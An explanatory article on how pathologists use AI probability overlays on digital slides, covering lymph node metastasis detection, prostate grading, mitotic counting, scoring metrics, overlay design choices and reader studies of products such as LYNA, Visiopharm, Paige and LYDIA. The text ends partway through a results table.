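# AI probability overlays in pathologists' review of digital slides

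## Reading tissue slides on screen, and how readers are scored

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue through a microscope or, increasingly, on a computer screen. Image models, which learn to recognise patterns from labelled examples, can estimate how likely each small patch of a digital slide is to contain tumour. Software displays those estimates as an AI probability overlay, which uses outlines, colours or boxes to point the pathologist to suspicious areas. The pathologist still makes the diagnosis, so an accurate model is of little use unless pathologists using the overlay find more tumours or work faster, and notice when a mark is wrong or missing.

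Most of the research concerns three tasks: finding breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, finding and grading prostate cancer, and counting dividing cells in a tumour.

### From tissue to whole-slide image

A laboratory soaks the tissue in formalin, which preserves the structure of the cells, and sets it in paraffin wax. A technician then cuts thin slices from the wax block and lays them on glass. For *SurGen*, a published collection of 1,020 slide images, the slices were 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. Two dyes make the tissue's structure visible. Haematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. Pathologists call the result an H&E slide.

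A scanner photographs the entire slide at the magnification of a 20× or 40× microscope lens, which takes from several minutes to more than ten, according to the review *Digital Pathology in Dermatology*. The pathologist pans and zooms through the resulting file, called a whole-slide image, as on an online map.

Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, describe digital slides of about 10 gigapixels, in which each pixel covers 240 nanometres of tissue. An ordinary 1920 × 1080 monitor would need nearly 5,000 screenfuls to show one of them at full detail. A tumour deposit 0.2 mm across would fill less than half the width of a single screenful. Pathologists generally scan at low zoom instead and go closer where something looks odd, so they have to notice a small lesion when it is only a speck on the screen.

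Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), a team at Google and its sister company Verily, point out in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* that metastatic cells can resemble normal parts of a lymph node, such as histiocytes (a kind of immune cell), and that searching for them is tiring. They cite earlier research in which expert review changed the lymph node status of 24% of cases. They also cite an experiment in which pathologists working from H&E slides under simulated time pressure found only 38% of small metastases. Because the time pressure was artificial, the 38% figure indicates how hard the search is more than how often hospitals miss tumour.

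### Metastases in lymph nodes

To find out whether breast cancer has begun to spread, a surgeon injects a blue dye or a radioactive tracer near the tumour and removes the first lymph node it reaches, the sentinel node. If that node is clear, the risk of tumour in later nodes is below 5%. The laboratory slices the node at several depths, usually at least three. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports that the University Medical Center Utrecht prepares five slides per block of tissue. About two thirds of sentinel nodes contain no metastasis, so much of the work is confirming that nodes are clear.

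When a lymph node contains cancer, the category depends on the size of the deposit. The treatments below come from *De-escalation of axillary surgery in clinically node-negative (cN0) breast cancer* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of armpit surgery.

| Category | Size of deposit | Stage | Surgery to the remaining armpit nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | At most 0.2 mm, or at most 200 cells | pN0(i+) | None; doctors treat the node as negative |
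| Micrometastasis | Over 0.2 mm and up to 2 mm, or over 200 cells | pN1mi | None for a single deposit without high-risk features |
| Macrometastasis | Over 2 mm | pN1 or higher | Often none for one or two, given radiotherapy and drug treatment; removal for three or more |

Trials have made surgeons much less ready to remove the lymph nodes in the armpit, an operation that leaves 15% to 30% of patients with a swollen arm. In one trial of 934 patients with tumour deposits of at most 2 mm, 76.8% of those who kept their remaining nodes were alive and free of disease after ten years, against 74.9% of those who had them removed. A micrometastasis therefore affects surgery less than it once did. It still changes the stage, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues note that patients who have one generally need further treatment after the operation, whereas patients with only isolated tumour cells do not.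 However, even isolated cells can matter in patients who had chemotherapy before surgery.

### Prostate cancer and its grades

The pathologist looks for cancer in thin cores of prostate tissue, taken by a urologist with a needle, and grades any cancer by the shape of its glands. The grading system goes back to Donald Gleason, a pathologist who worked on American treatment trials in the 1960s. In pattern 3, the cancer still forms separate, well-shaped glands. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed, fused or merged into sieve-like sheets. Pattern 5 has hardly any glands, only single cells, cords or solid masses. Pathologists no longer report patterns 1 and 2 on biopsies.

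The Gleason score is the sum of the most common pattern and the second most common, so 3 + 4 describes a cancer made mostly of pattern 3. Five Grade Groups sort the scores by risk. A score of 3 + 3 or lower is Grade Group 1, 3 + 4 is Group 2, 4 + 3 is Group 3, a total of 8 is Group 4, and a total of 9 or 10 is Group 5.

A few cells can change a patient's grade substantially, because any amount of a higher pattern on a biopsy counts towards the score. In *Current grading of prostate cancer*, Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025) give the example of a biopsy with 96% pattern 3 and 4% of something that could be pattern 4 or pattern 5. If the pathologist decides on 4, the patient is in Grade Group 2 and may be able to have regular checks instead of treatment. If the pathologist decides on 5, the patient is in Grade Group 4 and needs treatment. The paper describes such cases as part of daily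 practice.

In about 5% of prostate biopsies, the pathologist finds a small group of glands with some features of cancer but too few for a diagnosis. Instead of a grade, the pathologist reports atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a label for uncertainty rather than a disease. Anbarasan, Raslan and colleagues (2024), in *Prostate cancer detection after atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP)*, followed 472 men with this label at an Oxford hospital, of whom 237 had a repeat biopsy. Within two years, 57 of the 237 turned out to have cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher, and another 77 had Grade Group 1. Doctors tended to choose men who looked riskier for a repeat biopsy, so the share with cancer among all men with ASAP is probably lower. Researchers who study overlays and score each answer as "cancer" or "no cancer" have to count ASAP as one or the other, and their choice changes the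 score.

### Counting dividing cells

Fast-growing tumours contain many dividing cells, which pathologists call mitotic figures. Such a cell has lost the membrane around its nucleus, and its chromosomes stick out like hairs. The mitotic count is the number of these cells in a set area, usually ten high-power fields (microscope views at 400× magnification). In breast cancer, that area is about 1 to 3 mm², according to *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning*.

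Most grading schemes require pathologists to count mitotic figures (dividing cells) in the "hot spot", where division is most frequent, so they must find that area first. *Deep learning algorithms out-perform veterinary pathologists* (Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) used 32 skin tumours from dogs in which pathologists had labelled every mitotic figure. The tumour on a slide covered about 150 mm² on average, and the standard counting area of 2.37 mm² is less than 2% of that. The dividing cells were clustered, so the count depended heavily on which area was chosen. That choice can change the grade, because grades use fixed cut-offs. In this type of dog tumour, the cut-off between low and high grade is seven mitotic figures; in a common scheme for human breast cancer, the score rises at 10 and again at about 20.

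Pathologists can also disagree about which cells are mitotic figures. Dying cells, shrunken nuclei and crushed tissue all resemble them, as Albahri, Kukuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology*. An overlay can help pathologists choose the area, the cells, or both.

### Immunohistochemistry and the reference standard

Researchers score a reader against the right answer, which they call the reference standard. For metastases, they can often get it from immunohistochemistry (IHC). The laboratory treats a neighbouring slice from the same block with antibodies that attach to one chosen protein and make it visible, typically in brown. The usual target in lymph nodes is cytokeratin. Breast cancer cells contain it and the normal cells of a node mostly do not, so a deposit nearly invisible on the H&E slide stands out.

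Pathologists make few mistakes with this stain, and Litjens and colleagues used it to label every slide that was unclear from H&E alone. They later rechecked the slides where the best algorithms disagreed with the label, and had to correct 3 labels out of 1,399. In the Netherlands, guidelines also require IHC when the H&E slides of a sentinel node appear free of tumour, before the pathologist reports the node as negative. Each stain costs roughly €25 and each node needs several, which is one reason for hospitals to take an interest in overlays. Pathologists still occasionally overlook tumour on IHC slides, and because the stained slice is next to the one the reader saw, a very small deposit may be in only one of them.

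IHC is less decisive in the prostate. The stain marks basal cells, an outer layer that benign glands normally have and invasive cancer lacks, so the pathologist has to infer cancer from missing stain. Between 5% and 23% of benign glands also fail to stain, according to *Diagnostic utility of α-methylacyl CoA racemase (P504S) & HMWCK*. A diagnosis of ASAP often remains unchanged after staining.

No such stain can provide a Gleason grade. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) relied on three specialists who graded each biopsy separately, reconsidered the cases where they disagreed, and met to resolve any remaining disagreements. Aubreville and colleagues likewise settled their mitotic figure labels by agreement between two pathologists. A reader who disagrees with a consensus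 grade may be an expert with a different opinion, whereas a reader who contradicts an IHC-confirmed metastasis is almost certainly wrong.

### Sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value

Suppose a pathologist reads 100 slides, 40 of which contain tumour. The counts are invented.

| | Reader reports tumour | Reader reports no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour present (40) | 34 | 6 |
| Tumour absent (60) | 3 | 57 |

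Sensitivity is the share of tumour slides that the reader catches, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of tumour-free slides that the reader clears, here 57 of 60, or 95%. Negative predictive value is the share of "no tumour" reports that are right, here 57 of 63, or 90%.

Negative predictive value depends on how common tumour is in the set. If only 100 of 1,000 slides contained tumour, the same reader would miss 15 and correctly clear 855. The value would rise to 98% with no change in skill. Researchers often add positive slides to a study to have enough to analyse. Steiner and colleagues did so with micrometastases, and predictive values from such a set do not apply to a hospital.

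It also helps to check what a study counts as a miss. In the same experiment, a reader who found a micrometastasis but classified it as isolated tumour cells got no credit for it.

### Weighted kappa

Grades need a different measure, because a grade can be slightly wrong or badly wrong. Bulten and colleagues placed every answer on a six-point scale, with 0 for benign and 1 to 5 for the Grade Groups, and calculated quadratically weighted kappa. The penalty for each disagreement is the square of the distance between the two grades. If the reference is Grade Group 2, an answer of 3 has a penalty of 1 and an answer of 4 has a penalty of 4. Kappa compares the average penalty with the average expected if the reader's grades were shuffled at random among the biopsies. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

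Suppose four biopsies have reference grades of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and a reader grades them 0, 1, 4 and 5. The penalty for the one disagreement is the squared difference, 4, which averages 1 per biopsy. Pairing each of the reader's grades with every reference grade gives 16 combinations, with an average penalty of 8. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. If the reader had graded the third biopsy 3 instead of 4, kappa would be 0.97.

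The squared penalties don't reflect what a step means for the patient. Calling a benign biopsy Grade Group 1 carries the same penalty as confusing Groups 4 and 5, although the first mistake gives a man without cancer a cancer diagnosis. Kappa also tends to be higher when the grades in a set vary widely, so values from different sets of biopsies are hard to compare.

### Reading the same slides twice

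The usual way to test an overlay is a crossover study, in which the same pathologists read the same slides with and without it. Steiner and colleagues gave 70 slides to six pathologists, who were randomly assigned to start with or without the overlay. In each session, the pathologists alternated between batches with the overlay and batches without it. At least four weeks later, they read the slides again in the same order, with the conditions swapped.

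Every reader and every slide appears in both conditions, so a slow pathologist or a difficult slide cannot skew the result. The washout period between sessions gives readers time to forget the slides. Swapping the conditions keeps practice and fatigue from favouring one of them. The design is common. *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* describes a similar study with 16 pathologists and 110 slides.

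Not every study randomises the order of assisted and unassisted grading. In the experiment by Bulten and colleagues, all the pathologists graded without help first and with help at least three months later, so any benefit from a second look at the same biopsy could be mistaken for a benefit of the overlay. To check for this, the researchers added 60 biopsies that the panel had never seen.

Even a well-balanced crossover study only simulates clinical practice. Readers in the Google experiment saw one slide at a time, without IHC or deeper slices, a limitation that Stumpe and Mermel (2018) acknowledge in *Applying Deep Learning to Metastatic Breast Cancer Detection*, the company's own announcement of the work. In a hospital, a pathologist who misses a deposit on one slide may find it on the next, so a gain in sensitivity per slide can be smaller when measured per patient.

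Studies also differ in when the overlay appears. In a concurrent read, the pathologist can see it from the start. The marks can guide the search and save time, but they may also draw attention away from unmarked tissue, and the read doesn't show what the pathologist would have concluded without them. In a second read, the pathologist records a diagnosis before seeing the overlay. This takes longer, but it shows which diagnoses the overlay changed, and whether for better or worse. The Google experiment and Bulten and colleagues both used concurrent reads. Bulten and colleagues call their later session a "second read", but in that session their panel had a marked copy beside each biopsy from the start.

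## How a model's scores become marks on the slide

For each slide, the model produces tens of thousands of scores. The software reduces these to the marks the pathologist sees, which may be a few outlines, a coloured map or a single crosshair. The software's designers decide how high a score must be to produce a mark, how many marks to show and where to draw them. Two products with equally accurate models can therefore mark the same slide very differently.

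### From patches to a probability map

A whole-slide image is too large for an image model to process at once, so the software cuts it into small squares called patches. One example is LYNA (LYmph Node Assistant), the Google system that Steiner and colleagues gave to their six pathologists. *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind it in detail.

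The software first discards the background, since tissue usually covers only a small part of the slide. It then divides the tissue into squares 128 pixels, or 32 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), wide, each large enough to hold several tumour cells. For each square, the model processes a 299-pixel window centred on it, so the surrounding tissue can influence the score, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Because a slide has no correct orientation, the software runs the model on eight rotated and mirrored versions of the window and averages the results. It then places each average at its square's position on the slide to form the probability map.

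The map is much coarser than the image. In training, the Google team counted a square as tumour if even one of its pixels lay inside a pathologist's outline, and those outlines often included normal cells and fat. A high score therefore suggests that the square contains some tumour, which may fill only a corner of it.

The slides in that work had between 10,000 and 400,000 patches each, with a median of 90,000. On slides with metastases, the median share of tumour patches was 2%, and the lowest was 0.01%.

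### Small error rates on a large slide

A slide has so many patches that a model can classify almost all of them correctly and still leave many false marks. The figures below are invented and assume a tumour-free slide of 100,000 patches, or about one square centimetre of tissue.

| Share of normal patches above the threshold | False patches on one slide | False patches on nine slides |
|---|---|---|
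| 1% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 900 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90 |

A round tumour deposit 0.2 mm across, the upper limit for isolated tumour cells, would cover about 31 patches on this slide. If the model highlights all 31 and wrongly highlights only 0.1% of the rest, it produces 100 false positives, and fewer than a quarter of the highlighted patches contain tumour.

In practice, errors cluster because neighbouring patches often show the same misleading tissue, so 100 false patches might merge into 10 or 20 marks. Liu and colleagues traced their model's errors to out-of-focus tissue, such as blurred immune cells, and to flaws from slide preparation. A slide with a large blurred area can have many false alerts while another has none.

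### Thresholds, merging and filtering

The software compares each score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches tumours with lower scores but also produces more false alerts, so developers often state how many tumours a model finds at a given number of false alerts. Liu and colleagues' model found 92.4% of the tumours in a public test set at an average of eight false alerts per tumour-free slide. A later version found 91% at one false alert per patient, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection* (2018). A pathologist who spent 30 hours on the same test set found 73% with no false alerts.

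The software also has to combine neighbouring patches, or one tumour could produce hundreds of marks. The simplest way is to join all touching patches above the threshold into one region. Liu and colleagues found that changing the threshold could shift the detection score by 10% to 20%, and that this method sometimes fused several nearby tumours into one. Fusing can mislead a pathologist about size. Two separate 1.2 mm deposits are micrometastases, but inside a single outline they could be mistaken for a macrometastasis.

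Liu and colleagues instead had their software mark the highest-scoring point, erase all scores within a set distance of it, and repeat this until no score above 0.5 was left. This makes fusing less likely, but it produces points rather than the regions needed to draw outlines.

A filter can then delete regions below a minimum size. This removes speckle, but a strict filter also deletes a few isolated tumour cells, which may fill only one or two patches. Speckle can also be accurate. When Liu and colleagues added a lower-magnification view of the tissue, their maps became smoother but no more accurate. Some specks in the rougher maps were real islands of normal tissue inside a tumour.

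### LYNA's cyan and green outlines

In the version that Steiner and colleagues tested, the software drew outlines on the slide. It used cyan for high-confidence regions, where a stricter threshold kept false alerts rare, and green for moderate-confidence regions, where a looser threshold picked up fainter tumours. The team picked these colours to stand out against the pink and purple of an H&E slide. Each line ran 32 micrometres, the width of one patch, outside the model's predicted edge so that it didn't cover the border between tumour and normal tissue that the pathologist needed to see.

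The designers also limited the number of green marks. If a slide had three or more cyan regions, the software showed all of them and no green ones. If it had fewer, the software added the highest-scoring green regions, up to a total of three marks. A slide with one cyan region and six green candidates would show one cyan outline and two green ones.

Steiner and colleagues based this rule on a pattern in the model's mistakes. When a slide had several false regions, they were often the same kind of normal tissue, and any true metastasis on that slide usually scored higher than nearly all of them. With this limit, 16 of the study's 24 tumour-free slides had no marks, seven had only green ones, and one had a cyan outline around a patch of dead fat.

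Because of this limit, unmarked tissue may have scored above the threshold. On a slide with four deposits outlined in cyan, a fifth, fainter one would have no outline. This matters little when the pathologist classifies the slide by its largest deposit, as in this study. It would matter more if three harmless look-alikes outscored the only real deposit on a slide, because the limit would leave that deposit unmarked. In the study, the software marked at least one region on every slide with a metastasis.

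In a pilot before the main experiment, the Google team also tried showing the full slide's probability map in a window beside the slide. This display did not save pathologists as much time as outlines on the slide, which the team found more intuitive. Steiner and colleagues concluded that a design should avoid distracting the reader with extra information. That is plausible, but the displays also differed in position, so the slower reading could have come from looking back and forth between windows, from the busier picture, or from both.

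### Visiopharm's three colours and the meaning of a score

Visiopharm's lymph node software first finds the tissue, then outlines suspicious regions in red, orange or yellow. It can mark more than three regions per slide. According to van Dooijeweert and colleagues, red corresponds to an operating point (a threshold) of 95%, orange to 80% and yellow to 50%. The software also gives a diameter for the largest suspicious area. Visiopharm's product page, *Metastasis Detection, AI*, labels the colours high, medium and low probability and describes the app as optimised for maximum sensitivity.

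In the leaflet that comes with the software, Visiopharm warns against reading a red outline as "95% likely to be tumour", because the percentages come from a formula called softmax and are not confidence in the usual sense.

A network that separates tumour from normal tissue typically outputs one raw number for each. Softmax converts these to scores by raising the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each number, then dividing each result by the sum of the two. Raw numbers of 3 for tumour and 0 for normal become 20.1 and 1, which gives scores of 0.95 and 0.05. The two scores always add up to 1, as probabilities would, but regions that score 0.95 could still turn out to be tumour only 40% of the time, because the formula uses only the raw numbers.

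Scores are calibrated when they match how often tumour is present, so that about 95% of regions scoring about 0.95 contain tumour. To check this, a laboratory would need a large set of its own slides on which the tumour regions are already known. It would group the regions by score, calculate the proportion in each group that contain tumour, and fit a correction wherever that proportion differs from the score. It would have to repeat the check if its scanner, stain or mix of patients changed.

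The mix matters because tumour patches are rare on real slides and common in training. Liu and colleagues, for example, sampled tumour and normal patches equally often during training. If a model trained this way were perfectly calibrated on its training patches, a score of 0.95 would be 19 times as common among tumour patches as among normal ones. On a slide where 2% of the patches contain tumour, only 28% of patches with that score would be tumour. On the invented slide above, with 31 tumour patches among 100,000, the share would be 0.6%. Visiopharm may train its model differently, but rare tumour has the same effect on any model trained on a balanced mix and not corrected afterwards.

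A model can do well in testing and still be poorly calibrated. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which for slides is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with tumour scores higher than a randomly chosen slide without. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. A pathologist can reasonably look at red outlines before yellow ones, but the colour alone does not show how often such marks are correct.

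### How many marks a specimen brings

In the CONFIDENT-B trial, van Dooijeweert and colleagues tested the Visiopharm app in routine work at the University Medical Center Utrecht. The average slide had 7.1 yellow, 1.7 orange and 1.7 red marks, and the average specimen had about nine slides. The table multiplies these per-slide averages by nine.

| Colour | All patients | No treatment before surgery | Treatment before surgery |
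|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15.3 | 8.1 | 27.9 |
| Orange | 15.3 | 13.5 | 18.9 |
| Yellow | 63.9 | 48.6 | 90.0 |
| Total per nine slides | 94.5 | 70.2 | 136.8 |

At two seconds per mark, 95 marks would take just over three minutes, about two thirds of it on yellow ones. Under LYNA's rule, nine slides with no cyan regions could have at most 27 marks. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Visiopharm, because its longer list relies less on the software's ranking.

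Most of the false alerts were yellow or orange. They included blood vessels, nerves and immune cells, which the pathologists recognised easily. One micrometastasis in the trial had only yellow and orange outlines, and the pathologist overlooked it, so yellow marks are worth checking even though very few of them are metastases.

The number of marks to check nearly doubled for patients who had treatment before surgery, which almost always included chemotherapy, and the number of red marks more than tripled. The pathologist therefore has the most marks to check in the specimens where even isolated tumour cells can change treatment.

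Moving from one mark to the next was also slow in the Visiopharm viewer. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues instead want a gallery for each colour, with thumbnails of all the marked spots. They had already built one for their own software for dividing cells, and they think the lymph node app needs one before routine use.

### Gleason colours, crosshairs and boxes

Prostate overlays can also show the grade. The Radboud University Medical Center system that Bulten and colleagues tested outlines each cancerous gland in yellow for Gleason pattern 3, orange for pattern 4 or red for pattern 5. Red marks a higher score in Visiopharm's app, but here it marks a more dangerous pattern, so a doubtful pattern 5 gland gets the same red outline as an obvious one.

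The software draws the outlines on a copy of the biopsy image, shown beside the original. This leaves the original unmarked, but the pathologist has to match the two images by eye. The software also removes small specks and assigns a single pattern to each gland, which hides any sign that a gland was borderline.

The researchers chose to leave benign tissue unmarked, so a cancerous gland that the model missed has no mark, just like a benign gland that it scored correctly.

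The system also gives the percentage of each pattern, a Gleason score and a Grade Group, and these can differ from the impression the colours give. For biopsies from another laboratory, Bulten and colleagues set the software to leave a second pattern out of the score if its volume was below 5%. For the borderline biopsy in the previous section, with 96% pattern 3 and 4% of a higher pattern, the software would report Grade Group 1 even if the copy had orange or red outlines on it.

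*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of Paige Prostate, from the New York company Paige, that three English hospitals used. Paige helped to design and write up the study. The software's developers trained it on slides paired with the original pathology reports, without outlines of the tumours. Its detection module first classifies each entire slide as suspicious or not suspicious. On a suspicious slide, a crosshair then marks the one spot with the strongest evidence of cancer.

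The crosshair is quick to check, but a second cancer on the same slide gets no crosshair, whatever its size, and a slide with a "not suspicious" verdict has no mark at all. In the United States, the software provides the location only after the pathologist's first review of the slide, according to the *Paige Prostate* entry in AccessGUDID, the government's database of medical devices.

A newer Paige grading module can fade benign patches so that suspicious ones stand out, and it colours the areas where it predicts each Gleason pattern. Unlike outlining, fading makes any cancer the model missed harder to see, because that cancer fades along with the benign tissue.

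Some diagnoses have no label of their own in either module. The detection module does not separate ASAP from cancer. The grading module colours sieve-like glands as ordinary pattern 4, and it highlights cancer growing inside existing ducts as suspicious without naming it. The pathologist has to recognise all of these unaided. The three hospitals used the software without adjusting it to their own slides, although they had scanners from two manufacturers.

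For dividing cells, software can draw a small box around each candidate and outline a suggested hot spot for the count. It doesn't mark cells that score below the threshold, and a suggested hot spot can draw attention away from busier areas elsewhere in the tumour. Missing one cell matters more here than missing one patch of a large metastasis, because the grade depends on the total. Suppose a hot spot in one of the dog tumours contains eight dividing cells and the software boxes six of them. A pathologist who checks only the boxes will count six, which is below the cut-off of seven, and grade the tumour as low instead of high. Accepting false boxes can make the count too high. Galleries make the boxes faster to check, but they don't show cells the software missed.

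### Systems of 2025 and 2026

The newer lymph node systems differ from LYNA mainly in how they produce the scores. LYDIA, from the Greek company DeepPath, uses a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers train on unlabelled images and then reuse for particular tasks. In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for DeepPath, report training the foundation model on 15,380 slides from several organs. The model converts each patch into 384 numbers that describe its appearance, and two smaller models turn those numbers into tumour scores. One scores each patch separately, and the other also uses the positions and appearance of neighbouring patches.

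The software then averages the two scores, builds a map, rescales it, applies a threshold and highlights the resulting regions on the slide. It takes about three minutes per slide. Kalykakis and colleagues tested the same system on lymph nodes from patients with breast, bowel, lung and skin cancer, whereas Google developed LYNA for breast cancer alone.

Prostate software has begun to combine an overall result with a heatmap. Ibex Prostate Detect, from the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics, flags suspicious cases and slides and adds a heatmap of the suspicious tissue, according to CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025). The US device regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared it in January 2025 under the name Galen Second Read. A heatmap can show several suspicious areas at once, while Paige's detection module shows one.

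AI tools still have no common way of marking slides, so a pathologist who changes products may have to learn a new colour scheme. Most commercial lymph node tools display heatmaps or highlighted regions, but they are less standardised than tools for antibody-stained slides, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic and Prognostic Support in Breast Cancer*.

False alerts also remain common. Kalykakis and colleagues report 0.07 per square millimetre in breast cancer cases and 0.28 in lung cancer cases. On an average node of about 60 square millimetres, that comes to roughly 4 and 17 false alerts. Researchers in Utrecht compared LYDIA with Visiopharm's app on 1,012 tumour-free slides in *Head-to-head comparison of two artificial intelligence tools for detecting lymph-node metastases* (2025). Both tools produced substantial numbers of false alerts, and Visiopharm's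 generally produced more, especially in lung and breast cancer. Kalykakis and colleagues report that LYDIA averaged 7.6 per slide in that comparison, which comes to about 68 for a nine-slide specimen.

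## Controlled studies of finding metastases in lymph nodes

How much an overlay can add depends on how many metastases pathologists find without one. The usual comparison is with CAMELYON16, a competition for tumour-detecting software that ended in November 2016. To compare the programs with people, the organisers asked 11 Dutch pathologists to read the competition's 129 test slides under a microscope, with about two hours for the whole set. Of these slides, 22 contained a macrometastasis, 27 contained nothing larger than a micrometastasis, and 80 had no tumour.

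The pathologists took a median of 56 seconds per slide. On average, they recognised 93% of the slides with macrometastases but only 38% of those with micrometastases, or about 10 of the 27. Steiner and colleagues report that individual pathologists recognised between 15% and 63% of the slides with micrometastases.

Another pathologist read the same slides without a time limit and recognised 24 of the 27 micrometastases (89%). Extra time probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. This was only one reader, who worked on screen, had to mark every deposit, and took about 14 minutes per slide. The 11 panel members were used to the Dutch rule on IHC, so they may have habitually left the smallest deposits to the stain. Hospital readers probably recognise between 38% and 89% of micrometastases on H&E slides alone.

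### Google's experiment with six pathologists

The readers in the LYNA experiment began near the top of that range. Steiner and colleagues recruited six American pathologists from three practices, with 1 to 15 years of experience. None specialised in breast disease or read slides on screen in their daily work, though five had taken part in the earlier pilot. Three other pathologists set the reference standard from H&E and IHC slides. An observer timed each reading from when the image opened until the pathologist announced a diagnosis.

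The set contained 19 slides with micrometastases, so the six pathologists made 114 readings of them in each condition. They got 95 right without the overlay (83%) and 104 right with it (91%). If the overlay made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. Five of the six pathologists improved. The total gain was nine readings, an average of one and a half slides per pathologist. Six of the ten errors made with the overlay came from one slide that all six pathologists missed in both conditions.

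The pathologists had little room to improve on the other slides because they already read them accurately without the overlay. For macrometastases, they got 110 of 114 readings right without the overlay and 108 with it, a difference easily explained by chance. In 144 readings of tumour-free slides per condition, they reported tumour once without the overlay and never with it. With the overlay, every pathologist had higher sensitivity and specificity than the software alone, so they were not simply accepting its marks.

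The effect on reading time was larger.

| Slides | Number | Mean time without overlay | Mean time with overlay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour-free | 24 | 137 s | 111 s | −19% |
| Isolated tumour cells | 8 | 145 s | 124 s | −14% (could be chance) |
| Micrometastasis | 19 | 117 s | 61 s | −48% |
| Macrometastasis | 19 | 39 s | 34 s | −13% (could be chance) |

Review time for micrometastases fell from 117 seconds without assistance to 61 seconds with it, a saving of 48%. Steiner and colleagues give the saving as 52% in their discussion, but that is the assisted time as a share of the unassisted time.

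The pattern fits how pathologists search. They usually see a macrometastasis almost at once, with or without an outline. Finding a micrometastasis takes a long search, which an accurate outline can shorten. On a tumour-free slide there is nothing to find, so the pathologist has to decide when to stop looking.

Practice also made the readers faster. With or without the overlay, they were 23 seconds faster on tumour-free slides in their second session, and 12 seconds faster on micrometastases. On tumour-free slides, practice saved almost as much time as the overlay did. The crossover design kept this from distorting the result, but in a study where the assisted reading always comes second, the time saved by practice would look like an effect of the software. Steiner and colleagues found no practice effect on accuracy, so a fixed order seems to be a bigger problem for timings than for sensitivity.

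### The estimate of a 20% saving

Most slides in a hospital are free of tumour, so Steiner and colleagues adjusted their timings to a more realistic mix of roughly 75% tumour-free slides and 5% to 10% micrometastases. They estimated an overall time saving of about 20%. The table repeats the calculation using their mean times and counts all the remaining slides as macrometastases.

| Mix of slides | Without overlay | With overlay | Saving |
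|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 slides in the experiment | 106 s | 78 s | 26% |
| 75% tumour-free, 5% micro, 20% macro | 116 s | 93 s | 20% |
| 75% tumour-free, 10% micro, 15% macro | 120 s | 94 s | 21% |
| The same, with no saving on tumour-free slides | 120 s | 114 s | 5% |

The estimate is arithmetically correct, but at least three quarters of the saving comes from tumour-free slides. Without that part, the saving would be only about 5%. Halving the time for slides with micrometastases contributes little because those slides are uncommon.

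The time saved on tumour-free slides is also the hardest saving to trust. A pathologist can save time there only by searching unmarked tissue less thoroughly or by settling doubts sooner. Steiner and colleagues think the saving depended on the trust in the software that readers built up during the sessions. That trust carried almost no risk in this experiment, because LYNA had marked at least one region on every slide that contained a metastasis. The timings don't show whether a pathologist who has learned to read faster would still catch a metastasis that the software had missed.

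The 20% also applies only to the time spent looking at H&E slides, not to scanning, running the software, ordering stains or writing the report.

### Larger gains from Paige and DeepPath

Retamero, Gulturk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested Paige's software for finding breast cancer in sentinel nodes. Its developers had trained it on more than 32,000 slides from over 8,000 patients. Three pathologists read 167 slides twice, once with highlighted areas and once without, at least three weeks apart. Sixty-nine of the slides had metastases, and the set included a higher share of difficult cases than usual.

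The average reading time fell 55%, from 129 to 58 seconds per slide. Paige adds that it fell 69% on slides that the software classified as suspicious. In its summary of the study, the company describes the assisted reading as the later one, but also says, as the paper does, that the order was random. If the assisted reading did tend to come second, practice could have contributed, but the 71-second reduction is about three times the largest practice effect in the LYNA experiment.

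Two of the three pathologists became significantly better at finding metastases with the overlay. Their sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 93.5%, or by about 13 of the 69 tumour slides each. The third did not improve significantly, so the 19-point gain describes only the two readers who benefited most. The average for all three would be a fairer figure to compare with other studies. Three readers are too few to show whether one in three pathologists or one in ten would get little from the overlay.

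Paige reports that the software alone had a negative predictive value of 94.9%, so about one in 20 of the slides it cleared contained tumour. That share would be lower in a hospital.

Kalykakis and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DeepPath's LYDIA in early 2025. Four pathologists read 105 lymph node slides from four types of cancer. Sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3% and specificity from 89.2% to 92.5%, while the average time fell from 90 to 61 seconds.

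The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 slides with macrometastases, 30 with micrometastases, 15 with isolated tumour cells and 30 without tumour. Assuming those numbers, the count of correct readings changed as follows.

| Slides | Readings | Correct without LYDIA | Correct with LYDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastasis | 120 | 114 (95%) | 118 (98%) |
| Micrometastasis | 120 | 94 (78%) | 102 (85%) |
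| Isolated tumour cells | 60 | 24 (40%) | 42 (70%) |
| Tumour-free | 120 | 107 (89%) | 111 (93%) |

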